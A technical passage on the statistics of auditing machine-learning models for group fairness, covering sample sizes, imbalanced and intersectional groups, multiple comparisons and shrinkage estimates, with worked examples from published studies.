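Allowing for a tolerated gap means the test needs more people. If an auditor has to show that the gap exceeds 2 points, and it is really 5, the total rises from 864 people to about 2,400. Singh and colleagues suggest that a company auditing its own model might reverse the test, so that it can call the model fair only if the data rule out a gap larger than the tolerated one. If both groups' error rates are 5%, a company would need about 3,700 people for an 80% chance of showing that group B's is less than 2 points higher,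 whereas it could much more easily find "no significant difference" among 400 people.

### How to divide the sample

Moving people from one group to the other makes one error rate more precise and the other less so. One more person from group A reduces the variance of the gap by about $\sigma_A^2/n_A^2$, and one more from group B by about $\sigma_B^2/n_B^2$. At the best split these two reductions are equal, so the groups' sizes are in proportion to their standard deviations:

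$$\frac{n_A}{n_B} = \frac{\sigma_A}{\sigma_B} \qquad\qquad N_{\min} = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(\sigma_A+\sigma_B)^2}{(d-d_0)^2}$$

Neyman allocation sizes each group in proportion to its standard deviation. If the error rate is 5% in group A and 10% in group B, the standard deviations are 0.22 and 0.30, so 42% of the people should come from group A and 58% from group B. This requires 843 people in total, only 2% fewer than the 864 required with equal groups.

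Equal numbers are nearly optimal because standard deviations usually differ much less than error rates do. Exceptions occur when one group's error rate is close to zero. If the model errs on 1% of group A and 9% of group B, the best split takes 74% of the people from group B and needs 19% fewer people in total than an equal split. But the evaluator has to guess the error rates before testing anyone, and a wrong guess can put the extra people in the wrong group. Equal numbers are a safe default unless a pilot study or an earlier audit shows a large difference, or one group costs much more to recruit.

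### Measures that use only some of the people

A true positive rate depends only on people who really are positive. If a share π of a group is positive, *n* people include about π*n* who count. The variance per person tested is therefore

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{\text{TPR}\,(1-\text{TPR})}{\pi}$$

A difference in prevalence between groups can shift the best split further than a difference in error rates does. In the earlier disease example, 20% of group A and 5% of group B were ill, and the model was equally sensitive in both. Group B's standard deviation is then twice group A's, so two-thirds of the people should come from group B. Equal numbers would require 11% more people in total for the same precision.

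Precision depends only on the people whom the model flags. If it flags a share *f* of the group, *n* people yield about *fn* positive predictions, each of which is right with a probability equal to the precision. The same reasoning applies to the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of negative predictions that are right:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{precision}} = \frac{\text{precision}\,(1-\text{precision})}{f} \qquad\qquad \sigma^2_{\text{NPV}} = \frac{\text{NPV}\,(1-\text{NPV})}{1-f}$$

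The corresponding entries in Singh and colleagues' table have the true positive and true negative rates in the numerators, which appears to be a misprint. In the earlier example with 90% sensitivity and a disease rate of 5%, precision was 32% and the model flagged 14% of the patients. The correct variance is 0.32 × 0.68 / 0.14, or about 1.56, but the printed formula gives 0.64. An auditor who used the printed formula would collect data on only about 40% of the people needed.

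A group can have enough records overall but too few positives to compare true positive rates reliably. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of the reproducibility of fairness audits, compared error rates only for groups with at least 100 records, including at least 30 positives and 30 negatives. One comparison, for a model that predicted hospital readmission among diabetes patients, used 43 readmissions in one racial group and 31 in another. If the true positive rates were near 50%, the minimum detectable gap would be about 33 percentage points. This estimate is optimistic because it treats the readmissions as independent, when they came from only 38 and 24 patients.

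Some evaluators care more about estimating each group's rate accurately than about testing the gap between groups. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, calculated that estimating a true positive rate of 90% to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, takes 145 positive cases. Estimating it to within 2.5 points takes 562. If one person in ten is positive, an evaluator would need to test about 1,450 or 5,620 people from each group.

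### The income example

Singh and colleagues applied their formula to a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The data came from the American Community Survey, which covers a representative sample of US households. They measured the gaps between white and Black respondents, then calculated how many people an audit would need to detect gaps of the same size if it could choose the best split:

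| Measure | Gap | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Share predicted to have a high income | 9 points | 855 |
| True positive rate | 11 points | 1,379 |
| Precision | 6 points | 4,364 |
| True negative rate | 3 points | 6,540 |
| Negative predictive value | 0.3 points | 846,671 |

The model predicted a high income for 34.8% of Black respondents and 44.0% of white respondents, which gives variances of 0.227 and 0.246. With a gap of 0.093, the formula for the best split gives a total of 7.85 × (√0.227 + √0.246)² / 0.093², or 858 respondents. The best split is almost even, with about 419 Black and 436 white respondents. These add up to 855 rather than 858, probably because of rounding. The gap in predicted high-income rates is the easiest measure to audit, because an auditor can count the model's positive predictions without finding out what anyone earns.

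The gap in true positive rates is larger (79% for white respondents and 68% for Black respondents), but detecting it takes 1.6 times as many people because only high earners count towards these rates. If the auditor could recruit high earners directly, about 500 people would be enough.

The figure of 846,671 people is so large almost entirely because the gap is so small. The number of people needed is proportional to the inverse square of *d*, so a gap ten times larger, with the same variances, would require about 8,500. The figure is also only a rough estimate, because the gap is rounded to 0.3 points. Gaps of 0.25 and nearly 0.35 would both round to 0.3, but the smaller gap would require almost twice as many people.

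Singh and colleagues offer these numbers only as an illustration. In a real audit, the auditor should set *d* to the smallest gap that would matter, rather than copy a gap that someone has already measured. Few people would consider a gap of 0.3 points worth an audit of 850,000 examples.

### The price of imbalance

The figure of 855 applies if the auditor can recruit as many people from each group as the formula requires. In the survey data, 7% of respondents are Black. In a random sample with those proportions, the term in brackets in the general formula is 0.227/0.07 + 0.246/0.93, or 3.51, compared with 0.95 at the best split. The required sample rises from 855 to about 3,200 people, about 220 of them Black and nearly 3,000 white.

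The extra white respondents reduce the number of Black respondents needed from 419 to about 220. That number cannot fall much further, because detecting the gap would take about 206 Black respondents even if the auditor knew the white rate exactly. An auditor who already has plenty of sound data on group A can therefore save at most about half of the work of recruiting group B.

When both groups have the same variance, a simple rule gives the price of imbalance. With *N* people and a minority share *p*, the variance of the gap is

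$$\frac{\sigma^2}{pN} + \frac{\sigma^2}{(1-p)N} = \frac{\sigma^2}{p(1-p)N}$$

If a test set of *N* people has a share *p* in one group and the rest in another, and individual scores are independent with variance σ², the estimated difference between the group means has variance σ²/(*p*(1 − *p*)*N*). For a balanced set of *N′* people, the variance is 4σ²/*N′*. Setting the two equal gives *N′* = 4*p*(1 − *p*)*N*, the size of the balanced set that would estimate the difference with the same precision.

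| Minority share | What 1,000 cases are worth in balanced cases | Cases needed to match 1,000 balanced ones |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30% | 840 | 1,190 |
| 20% | 640 | 1,560 |
| 10% | 360 | 2,780 |
| 7% | 260 | 3,840 |
| 1% | 40 | 25,300 |

Moderate imbalance reduces a test set's value only slightly. A set with a 30% minority loses 16% of its value, so there is rarely a good reason to discard majority cases just to make the counts equal. When the minority is a small share of the set, the set's value is close to four times the number of minority cases, however many majority cases it contains.

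The rule overstates the value of an unbalanced test set when the smaller group also has the higher error rate. In the earlier example, with 380 people from group A and 20 from group B, the rule treats the set as equivalent to 76 balanced cases. If the error rate is 5% for group A and 10% for group B, the true figure is about 60.

Planning only for the total sample size can leave some groups with very few examples. In *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, a standard calculation for developing a model that predicts acute kidney injury gave a minimum sample size of 511 patients, but a random sample of that size would include only about 40 Black and 13 Asian patients.

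#### Power in simulated audits

Debelak (2026), in *FairTree*, simulated an automated system that scores essays and makes a systematic error for one group. Each test set had 500 essays, and the average error differed by 0.25 points between the groups, on a scale from 1 to 4. Debelak varied the size of the smaller group and recorded how often two tests detected the difference:

| Essays from the smaller group | Worth in balanced essays | Power, fluctuation test | Power, permutation test |
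|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 180 | 32% | 19% |
| 100 | 320 | 91% | 28% |
| 150 | 420 | 99% | 37% |
| 200 | 480 | 99.8% | 38% |
| 250 | 500 | 99.9% | 34% |

The fluctuation test sorts the essays by group, keeps a running total of the errors, and reports a disparity if the total differs too much from what chance would produce. It almost always detected the disparity when the minority group made up 30% of the essays, but its power fell sharply as that share dropped from 20% to 10%.

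Imbalance explains only part of the collapse. By the formula above, a direct comparison of 50 essays with 450 would detect this gap roughly 80% of the time, before any correction for testing several attributes. The running total is weaker for very small groups because its signal shrinks in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), while in a direct comparison the ratio of the gap to its standard error shrinks only with the square root of that quantity. The advantage of the fluctuation test is that the auditor can use it to search many attributes, including continuous ones such as age, without naming the groups first.

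The permutation test shuffles the group labels many times to see how large a difference arises by chance. It did poorly even with equal groups, probably because it compares average squared errors, which a shift of 0.25 points in one direction barely changes. The fluctuation test also uses the direction of the errors. More data from the minority would not have helped the permutation test much.

A larger disparity can be detectable even when one group is small. When Debelak doubled the gap to 0.5 points in a related simulation, again with 50 of the 500 essays from the minority, the fluctuation test detected a disparity 94% of the time.

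### Detecting a gap and measuring its size

Measuring the size of a gap between groups takes far more people than detecting that a gap exists. *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (Ji, Smyth and Steyvers, 2020) simulated a test set in which 20% of people belonged to a minority group and 20% of each group were positive. The true positive rates for the two groups were 95% and 90%. An evaluator would need at least 96,000 labelled cases for a 95% chance of measuring this 5-point gap to within one point.

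The variance formula explains this figure. An error of at most one point in 95% of samples means a standard error of 1/1.96, or 0.51 points. Only 4% of the cases are positives from the minority, and 16% are positives from the majority. If the minority has the lower true positive rate, the variance of the gap is

$$\frac{0.09}{0.04N} + \frac{0.0475}{0.16N} \approx \frac{2.55}{N}$$

which gives an *N* of about 98,000, close to the simulated result. The same calculation shows how much a better design would save:

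| Design | Cases to measure the gap to within 1 point | Cases to detect it with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 20% minority, 20% positive | 98,000 | 8,000 |
| Equal groups, 20% positive | 53,000 | 4,300 |
| Equal groups, positives only | 11,000 | 860 |

Balancing the groups cuts the number of examples needed almost by half, and collecting only positive cases cuts it by another four-fifths. The second reduction saves work only if the evaluator can find positives without labelling everyone, for example from hospital records. If experts have to examine five people to find each positive, they do as much work as before. A test set with only positive cases also can't be used to measure false alarms.

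Very few audits need to measure a gap to within one point, so most don't need 96,000 examples. But commonly used test sets are often too small even to detect a gap. Ji and colleagues used six test sets, which had between 40 and 13,730 cases. They drew repeated samples of labelled cases from each set and compared the estimated gaps with the gap in the full set. With 200 labelled cases from the Adult census dataset, estimates of the gap between men's and women's true positive rates were off by 15 to 16 points on average. Across four of the datasets, many estimates from samples of 50 to 200 cases were two or three times too large, and a fair number reversed the direction of the gap. The team therefore developed a method that also uses unlabelled data.

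Small test sets also exaggerate the gaps they detect. In the first example, with 200 people per group, the standard error of 2.6 points means a measured gap has to exceed about 5.1 points to be significant. Every significant result in the right direction would then overstate the true gap of 5 points.

### When errors are rare

A good face recognition system may err so seldom that a test set contains no errors at all. The usual formula then gives a standard error of zero and a confidence interval that has no width, as Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, point out. The error rate is not really known to be zero. If it is *e*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

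$$(1-e)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system makes no errors on 1,000 people from group A and none on 50 people from group B, its error rate could be as high as 0.3% in group A and about 6% in group B. The group B result would be unsurprising even if the system made errors on one person in fifty from that group.

To compare two rare error rates, it helps to count errors instead of people. When *e* is small, the variance *e*(1 − *e*) is close to *e*, and detecting a doubling from *e* to 2*e* takes about

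$$\frac{7.85\,(e+2e)}{e^2} \approx \frac{23.5}{e}$$

people per group. They would produce about 24 errors in group A and 47 in group B, so the evaluator needs some 70 errors in total however rare errors are. For error rates of 5% and 10%, 432 people per group produce about 65. For 0.1% and 0.2%, collecting enough errors takes 23,500 people per group.

The normal approximation behind most of these formulas also breaks down in small samples with only a few errors. Anglin simulated samples from classifiers with known accuracy. With fewer than 50 cases and high accuracy, the standard 95% interval often contained the true value less than 90% of the time, and in some conditions 60% or less. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025) examines the same problem in tests of language models and also covers questions that come in related groups. The central limit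 theorem (CLT) justifies the normal approximation.

A simple fix, the Agresti–Coull interval, adds two imaginary successes and two failures to the data before applying the standard formula. The Wilson interval uses a different formula and gives nearly the same result. If a model finds 88% of 30 positive cases, the standard interval runs from 76% to almost 100%, and the Wilson interval from 72% to 96%.

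Some groups are too small for any result to be significant. Suppose a lender's model refuses 90% of all applicants, including all 20 from one group. If that group's underlying refusal rate were also 90%, this would happen by chance 12% of the time. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated the smallest groups for which a test at the 5% level could find a disadvantage. When the overall refusal rate is 90%, the group needs at least 35 people, all of them refused. When the overall rate is 50%, a group of ten is enough if nine are refused. These limits matter when an evaluator divides people by several attributes at once.

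### Several images of one person

The formulas assume independent cases, so an evaluator has to discount repeated photographs of one person. The intraclass correlation *r* measures how similar the results are across photographs of the same person. It is 1 if the system gets either all of each person's photographs right or all of them wrong, and 0 if the results for two photographs of one person are no more alike than the results for photographs of two different people.

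With *m* pictures of a person, each result has variance σ² and a correlation of *r* with the other *m* − 1. The variance of the person's average is therefore

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\,r\bigr]$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of pictures by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of pictures, each of a different person, that would be equally informative.

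Detecting the gap between error rates of 5% and 10% took 432 people per group with one picture each. If the evaluator takes five pictures of each person and *r* is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3, or 2.2. Each group then needs about 950 pictures (432 × 2.2) of 190 people. The extra pictures more than halve the number of people to recruit, but adding more pictures per person can't reduce it below 432 × 0.3, or about 130. With the same *r*, FHIBE's 10,318 images of 1,981 people would provide as much information as about 4,600 pictures of different people.

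Design effects can be large in practice. Miller reports that on MGSM, a test in which language models answer the same school mathematics questions in several languages, the correct standard error was 1.88 times the naive one. The design effect is the square of that ratio, about 3.5. MGSM's 2,500 items are translations of only 250 questions, and they give about as much precision as 700 independent items would.

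For face matching, Fogliato and colleagues used a public collection of photographs to estimate how many people and pictures a test needs. They considered false rejections, in which the system fails to match two pictures of the same person, at an error rate of 1%. About 820 people with 5 pictures each, 400 with 10, or 300 with 15 gave confidence intervals of the same width. These designs need about 4,100, 4,000 and 4,500 pictures in total, so going from 10 to 15 pictures per person reduces the number of people but increases the number of pictures. Some pictures in the collection were taken years apart, and near-identical pictures from a single session would add less information.

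Comparisons used to measure false matches, in which the system confuses two different people, are also not independent, because each picture is used in many of them. With 50 people and five pictures of each, an evaluator can make 30,625 comparisons between different people, but they all involve the same 50 faces. Fogliato and colleagues simulated such a test for two equally accurate algorithms and found that three of the six methods they tried for calculating confidence intervals could have led an evaluator to conclude that one algorithm was worse. They recommend a Wilson interval with its variance adjusted for the repeated use of the same people.

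## Groups defined by several attributes at once

Suppose a test set contains equal numbers of younger women, older women, younger men and older men. A model errs on 5% of the younger women and older men, and on 15% of the older women and younger men. Its error rate is then 10% for women, for men, for younger people and for older people. An evaluator who checked gender and age separately would find no disparity.

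Groups defined by several attributes at once are called intersectional. The term comes from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who described discrimination against Black women that neither race nor gender alone explains. These groups are hard to measure because every added attribute divides the same data into smaller groups.

### How quickly the groups empty

*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients from hospital records, of whom 2,689 are women. Of these women, 620 are over 80, and 6 of the 620 are Hispanic. Crossing gender, four age bands and four racial or ethnic categories gives 32 groups, and nearly half of them have fewer than 25 patients.

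In FHIBE, the image collection that Sony AI built for fairness testing, Xiang and colleagues count 1,234 groups by age band, pronoun, ancestry subregion and skin tone. The largest group has 1,129 images, the smallest has one, and the median is nine. Since FHIBE has about six images of each main subject, nine images may show only one or two people. These counts are also inflated, because anyone who gave their ancestry only as "Africa" counts towards every African subregion. If each appearance of a person counted towards only one group, the average group would have fewer than nine images.

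A group defined by several attributes can be much smaller than the groups defined by each attribute alone. In FHIBE's pose estimation results, Xiang and colleagues count 10,941 appearances of people in images. People aged 60 or over account for 484 of these (4.4%), people with the lightest skin type for 533 (4.9%) and people who use "she" for 5,037 (46%). If these attributes were unrelated, about 11 appearances would combine all three, and adding ancestry from the Americas (6.5%) would leave fewer than one. The attributes are in fact related, so some combinations are more common than they would be by chance and others are missing.

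Sony AI planned for its image benchmark, FHIBE, to be spread roughly evenly across 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, report that the crowdsourced collection missed this target, with too many younger people and people of African and Asian ancestry, and too few older people. Meeting the target would still have left the groups small, because by the earlier estimate FHIBE's images are equivalent to about 4,600 pictures of different people, or 92 per group. If one group's error rate were 5%, a test with 92 people per group would reliably detect a difference from another group's rate only if it were about 13 percentage points or more.

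Larger collections have the same problem:

| Test set | Groups by gender and age | Median size | Groups with skin tone added | Median size | Smallest and largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHIBE | 23 | 23 | 92 | 42 | 1 and 1,168 |
| Casual Conversations v1 | 12 | 220 | 62 | 38 | 1 and 129 |
| Casual Conversations v2 | 23 | 23 | 137 | 5 | 1 and 909 |
| FACET | 9 | 2,070 | 82 | 284 | 1 and 12,506 |

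These figures also come from Xiang and colleagues. The counts for Casual Conversations, a pair of video collections from Meta, are probably of people, because they are too small to be counts of videos. FHIBE's median rises when skin tone is added because its large gender-and-age groups split into many new groups, while its tiny ones split into few. At least 13 of the 23 gender-and-age groups involve pronouns other than "he" or "she", and these groups are tiny.

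#### Balance on each attribute is not balance on combinations

A test set of 400 people, half of them women and half of them over 50, might have 100 people in each of the four combinations. Or it might have 190 younger women, 190 older men, 10 older women and 10 younger men. Both sets are balanced by gender and by age, so a recruiter who wants balanced combinations has to set a quota for each one.

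FairFace, a collection of face images meant to be balanced on race, age and gender, is far from balanced when these attributes are combined. Krug and Stober (2025), in *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models*, divided its 86,744 training images into 126 groups. An even split would give 688 images per group, but the groups range from 22 images (Middle Eastern women over 70) to 2,972 (White women in their twenties). Much of the imbalance comes from age, since only 842 images show people over 70. Krug and Stober limited each group to 640 images, which reduced the imbalance but did not add images to the smallest groups.

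### Thousands of comparisons

The 92 FHIBE groups defined by gender, age and skin tone form 92 × 91 / 2 = 4,186 pairs. If the model performed equally well for every group, testing every pair at the 5% level would still produce about 209 statistically significant gaps by chance, on average.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%. For 4,186 pairs the level becomes 0.0012%, and a gap has to exceed 4.38 standard errors instead of 1.96. In the sample size formula for two groups, (1.96 + 0.84)² becomes (4.38 + 0.84)², so each group needs about 3.5 times as many people. The table shows how this number grows if the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a particular gap between error rates of 5% and 10%:

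| Comparisons | Number of tests | People per group | Relative to one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 1 | 432 | 1 |
| All pairs of 10 groups | 45 | 930 | 2.1 |
| 92 groups, each against one reference group | 91 | 1,020 | 2.4 |
| All pairs of 50 groups | 1,225 | 1,340 | 3.1 |
| All pairs of 92 groups | 4,186 | 1,500 | 3.5 |
| All pairs of 1,234 groups | 760,761 | 2,150 | 5.0 |

The correction itself adds fairly little to the number of people needed, because large chance deviations are very rare. The audit becomes impractically large because it must fill so many groups. With 1,500 people in each of 92 groups, it would need 138,000 people, compared with 864 for a single pair.

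Xiang and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction to their comparisons of FHIBE groups and left out groups with fewer than ten people. They compared pairs with the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks the scores of both groups together and checks whether one group's scores tend to rank higher. With one score per person, the lowest possible *p*-value for two groups of ten is about 0.0011%, which requires every score in one group to be higher than every score in the other. That is just below the corrected threshold for 92 groups, but with 97 or more groups, no pair of ten-person groups could pass. Using several images per person as separate scores would make the threshold easier to reach but would overstate the evidence.

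### The gap between the best and the worst group

Many audits summarise their results by the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates. This gap is biased upwards. Suppose a model has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten groups, and the evaluator tests 100 people from each. The standard error of each group's measured rate is 3 percentage points. The highest and lowest of ten independent, normally distributed measurements are on average 3.08 standard errors apart, so the expected gap is about 9 points, although the true gap is zero.

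Dividing the same 1,000 people into more groups makes this worse:

| Groups | People per group | Expected gap when all true rates are 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 1.5 points |
| 5 | 200 | 5 points |
| 10 | 100 | 9 points |
| 20 | 50 | 16 points |
| 50 | 20 | 27 points |

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examined six summary measures of disparity between groups, including the difference and the ratio between the best and worst groups, the average distance from the mean, and the variance across groups. In simulations of 5,000 people divided evenly into 5 to 150 groups, all six measures overestimated the true disparity, and the overestimate grew with the number of groups. An auditor who measured disparity across 15 age groups and then across 40 language groups could therefore conclude that a model treats language groups less equally, even if the true disparities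 were the same.

#### Correcting for chance variation

The bias is easiest to remove from the variance. Measured rates vary because the true rates differ and because each measurement has a sampling error, and on average these two sources add up. An estimate of the true variance across *K* groups therefore subtracts the average squared standard error:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g}(\hat e_g-\bar e)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{g}\hat\sigma_g^2$$

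Here $\hat e_g$ is a group's measured error rate, $\bar e$ is the average of these rates and $\hat\sigma_g$ is the group's standard error. In the example with ten groups, the measured rates have an expected variance of 9 squared points, all of it from sampling error, so the corrected estimate is zero on average. Lum and colleagues set negative estimates to zero.

Finding a confidence interval for this estimate requires a second correction. A common method is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the test set, with replacement, and recalculates the result each time. But the test set's rates already differ from the true rates by chance, and resampling adds a second layer of chance variation. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract almost twice the sampling variance from each bootstrap result. They tested this with 100 simulated groups, counting how often a 95% interval contained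 the true variance:

| Simulated groups | No correction | One correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes, equal performance | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal sizes, equal performance | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal sizes, unequal performance | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal sizes, unequal performance | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The double correction was also tested on a model that predicts high incomes from the Adult census data. Of the roughly 14,650 people in the test set, 86% were white and only about 15 were over 85. Without correction, the intervals indicated that true positive rates differed by race and by age. With the double correction, both intervals included zero, so neither difference could be established.

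The correction also works poorly for the smallest groups. It estimates sampling variance as $\hat e_g(1-\hat e_g)/n_g$, which is always zero for a group of one, because the measured error rate must be either 0 or 100%. The formula therefore subtracts nothing for the least reliable measurements. Lum and colleagues note that many combinations of race and ten-year age band in the Adult data contain a single person, so an auditor would still have to merge or exclude some groups. A corrected variance also does not show which group has the highest error rate.

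Xiang and colleagues tested for significance before choosing the largest gap, which solves only part of the problem. Their measure is one minus the ratio of the worst group's median score to the best group's, taken from the pairs that passed the corrected test. The test removes most gaps that chance alone could produce. But the largest remaining gap still tends to be exaggerated, because groups whose scores happened to be extreme are more likely to be selected.

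### Leaving out small groups, or choosing a few in advance

The simplest remedy is to set a minimum group size. This avoids the least reliable estimates, but any conclusion about everyone then depends on the excluded groups resembling the others. Xiang and colleagues' minimum of ten people would exclude at least half of FHIBE's 1,234 groups, because at least half have nine or fewer images. The model may perform worst on the excluded groups, particularly if they were also rare in its training data. Herlihy and colleagues point out that merging them into a category such as "other" can combine people with little in common, so that one group's good results hide another's bad ones.

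Ten people are also too few to estimate an error rate reliably. If a model's true error rate is 10%, it has a 35% chance of making no errors on a group of ten. The minimum helps in choosing which groups to compare, but it doesn't make the comparisons precise.

An evaluator can instead choose a few groups before seeing any results, as *Gender Shades* did with four groups defined by gender and skin type. Four groups form six pairs, and a Bonferroni correction for six tests raises the number of people needed per group by only about half. This works well if the evaluator already has good reason to expect a problem in those groups, for instance from complaints or earlier audits, but it cannot find disparities in combinations that were not included.

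Choosing the groups after looking at the results brings back the multiple comparisons problem, even if the evaluator reports only one test. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) suggests splitting the data when there are too many possible groups to list. The auditor searches one part for groups with high error rates, for example with a decision tree, and tests only those groups on the other part. Both steps then have a smaller sample.

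### Sharing information between groups

Statistical models can improve the estimate for a small group by using results from other groups. One well-established approach, called empirical Bayes, pulls each measured rate towards the average, and pulls harder when the group is small:

$$\text{estimate}_g = \bar e + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_g^2}\,(\hat e_g-\bar e)$$

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true error rates across groups, which the method estimates from the data. Suppose the average error rate is 10%, τ is 5 points, and a model errs on 20% of the people tested in some group. The estimate for that group is about 19% if it has 400 people, but about 12% if it has ten, because two errors in ten are weak evidence that the group differs from the others.

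This reduces the average error across groups, but it assumes the groups are broadly alike. A small group on which the model truly fails 20% of the time would also receive an estimate of about 12%. An auditor looking for badly served minorities should therefore report the raw rate and its interval next to the adjusted rate.

Herlihy and colleagues use a more specific kind of similarity. Their structured regression predicts each group's result from the effects of its race, age and gender, so an estimate for Hispanic women over 80 also draws on other Hispanic patients, other women and other people over 80. It can include factors such as previous hospital visits too. Each full combination has its own effect as well, in case the separate attributes do not explain its result. The method chooses the effects $\theta_j$ that minimise

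$$\sum_g \frac{1}{\sigma_g^2}\,(\text{predicted}_g-\text{measured}_g)^2 + \lambda\sum_j|\theta_j|$$

The first part rewards predictions close to the measured results, with more weight on precise measurements. The second part penalises large effects, and λ controls how strongly. The method returns every group's raw result if λ is zero and gives all groups the same estimate if λ is very large. Herlihy and colleagues choose a value in between by checking predictions against data left out of the fit.

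One test of structured regression used 73,988 hospital admissions as the full population, so that the true results were known, and drew 20 test sets of 5,000 from it. Structured regression, empirical Bayes and the older James–Stein method, which also pulls results towards an average, were all much more accurate than the raw results, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Structured regression tended to do best on the small groups. Another method, model-based metrics, gave narrower confidence intervals, but they missed the true value far too often.

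The gain in certainty was smaller than the gain in accuracy. Structured regression's intervals were at most 20% narrower than the standard ones. Getting a 20% reduction with the standard method would take about 1.6 times as many people, or nine or ten instead of six. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) similarly objects that Bayesian models may estimate a group's result more accurately but do not support the same statistical and ethical analysis as a confidence interval.

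#### Does the combination add anything?

The same kind of regression can test whether a group's error rate is higher than the separate effects of its attributes would predict. Suppose a model errs on 5% of white men, 9% of white women and 11% of Black men. If the effects of race and gender add up, it should err on 15% of Black women. An error rate of 25% would point to an additional problem specific to Black women, and developers might need to collect more training data from them.

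The additional effect of a combination of attributes is hard to detect. In a test set divided equally among the four groups, the gap between women and men compares two halves of the data. The additional effect is the difference between two such gaps, each based on half the data, so its standard error is twice that of the overall gap. Detecting it takes about four times as many people as detecting a gender gap of the same size. A model without combination effects may therefore fit a small test set well even when such effects exist.

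Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable difference between groups in the hospital data in the share of readmitted patients that the model missed. They attribute this to the small samples and do not conclude that the model worked equally well for all groups.

### Bounds that hold for every group at once

Cherian and Candès instead calculate a bound on the disparity of every group in a large collection, without assuming that groups resemble one another. The bounds have a chosen probability, such as 95%, of all being correct at once. A disparity here is the difference between a group's result and a target, such as the overall error rate. The groups may overlap, so the collection can include women, Black women and Black women under 25.

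The procedure for finding how much worse than average each group is, at the least, has four steps:

1. Calculate every group's disparity in the test set.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size from the test set, with replacement, and recalculate all the disparities.
3. Measure how far each group's disparity has risen, scale this by the group's size, and record only the largest scaled rise among all the groups.
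4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times, and find the value that the largest rise exceeded in only 5% of the repetitions. Convert this value back to each group's scale and subtract it from the group's disparity.

Because the margin allows for the largest error in any group, an auditor can search all the groups and report the worst without further correction. A Bonferroni correction would treat 1,000 overlapping groups as 1,000 separate chances of a false alarm. Resampling accounts for the tendency of results for overlapping groups, such as women and Black women, to rise and fall together, so the margins can be narrower. To certify that no group's error rate is far above average, an auditor needs upper bounds, which can be found by reversing the direction in steps 3 and 4.

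How the margin scales with group size determines which groups get useful bounds. In the simplest version, the margin is inversely proportional to the square of a group's share of the data, so a group making up 1% would have a margin 2,500 times as wide as one making up half. Cherian and Candès therefore rescale it. In one of their examples, groups above 1% of the data have margins inversely proportional to the square root of their size, as in an ordinary confidence interval. Below 1%, the margins widen quickly, and a group of 0.25% has a margin 16 times as wide as a group of 1%. The auditor has to choose this threshold, and the margins for the smallest groups are still too wide to be useful.

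The guarantee assumes that the test cases are independent draws from the population of interest, and it is exact only in large samples. In one simulation, the bounds should all have held in 90% of trials, but they did so in 81% to 85% of trials with 100 to 400 cases and in about 88% with 800 or 1,600. A collection with several pictures of each person, such as FHIBE, would need a version of the method that resamples people instead of pictures.

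#### Flagging groups for investigation

Wrongly certifying that a model is safe for a group usually does more harm than wrongly flagging a group for investigation. For flags, Cherian and Candès therefore use a less strict standard, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are wrong. They control it with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. With *m* groups and a limit of 10%, the auditor sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 10% times its rank divided by *m*, and flags its group and all those before it. The threshold for the smallest *p*-value is the same as under Bonferroni, but the thresholds for later ones are higher and so easier to meet.

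They applied this to 6,781 defendants scored by COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. They looked for combinations of race, sex and age with a false positive rate at least 5 percentage points above average, meaning that the program wrongly rated unusually many defendants in those groups as high-risk. With the false discovery rate limited to 10%, the method flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. Among African-American defendants, whom earlier analyses had treated as a single group, the disparity was concentrated among the young.

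The choice of measure changed which groups the method flagged. When set instead to find groups in which a high-risk rating was correct less often, by at least 5 points, it flagged only women, women under 25 and Caucasian women under 25. These groups are nested, so the flags may reflect a single problem among women under 25 rather than three separate ones.

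## When a small unbiased set is better than a large biased one

A large test set that is imbalanced but otherwise unbiased can still show how a model performs on each group if the evaluator splits the results by group. Suppose an unbiased set has a million examples, 1% of them from group B. By the 4*p*(1 − *p*) rule, it is equivalent to a balanced set of about 40,000. With error rates of 5% in group A and 10% in group B, the measured gap would have a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, compared with 1.2 points for a balanced set of 1,000 people per group. An evaluator who has such a large set, with reliable group labels, would benefit from building a small balanced one only to study much rarer groups.

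A small unbiased test set can give a more accurate result than a large biased one, because adding examples does not remove selection bias. To compare the two, an evaluator can estimate how large a random sample would have to be to give a result as accurate as the biased set's.

### Meng's identity

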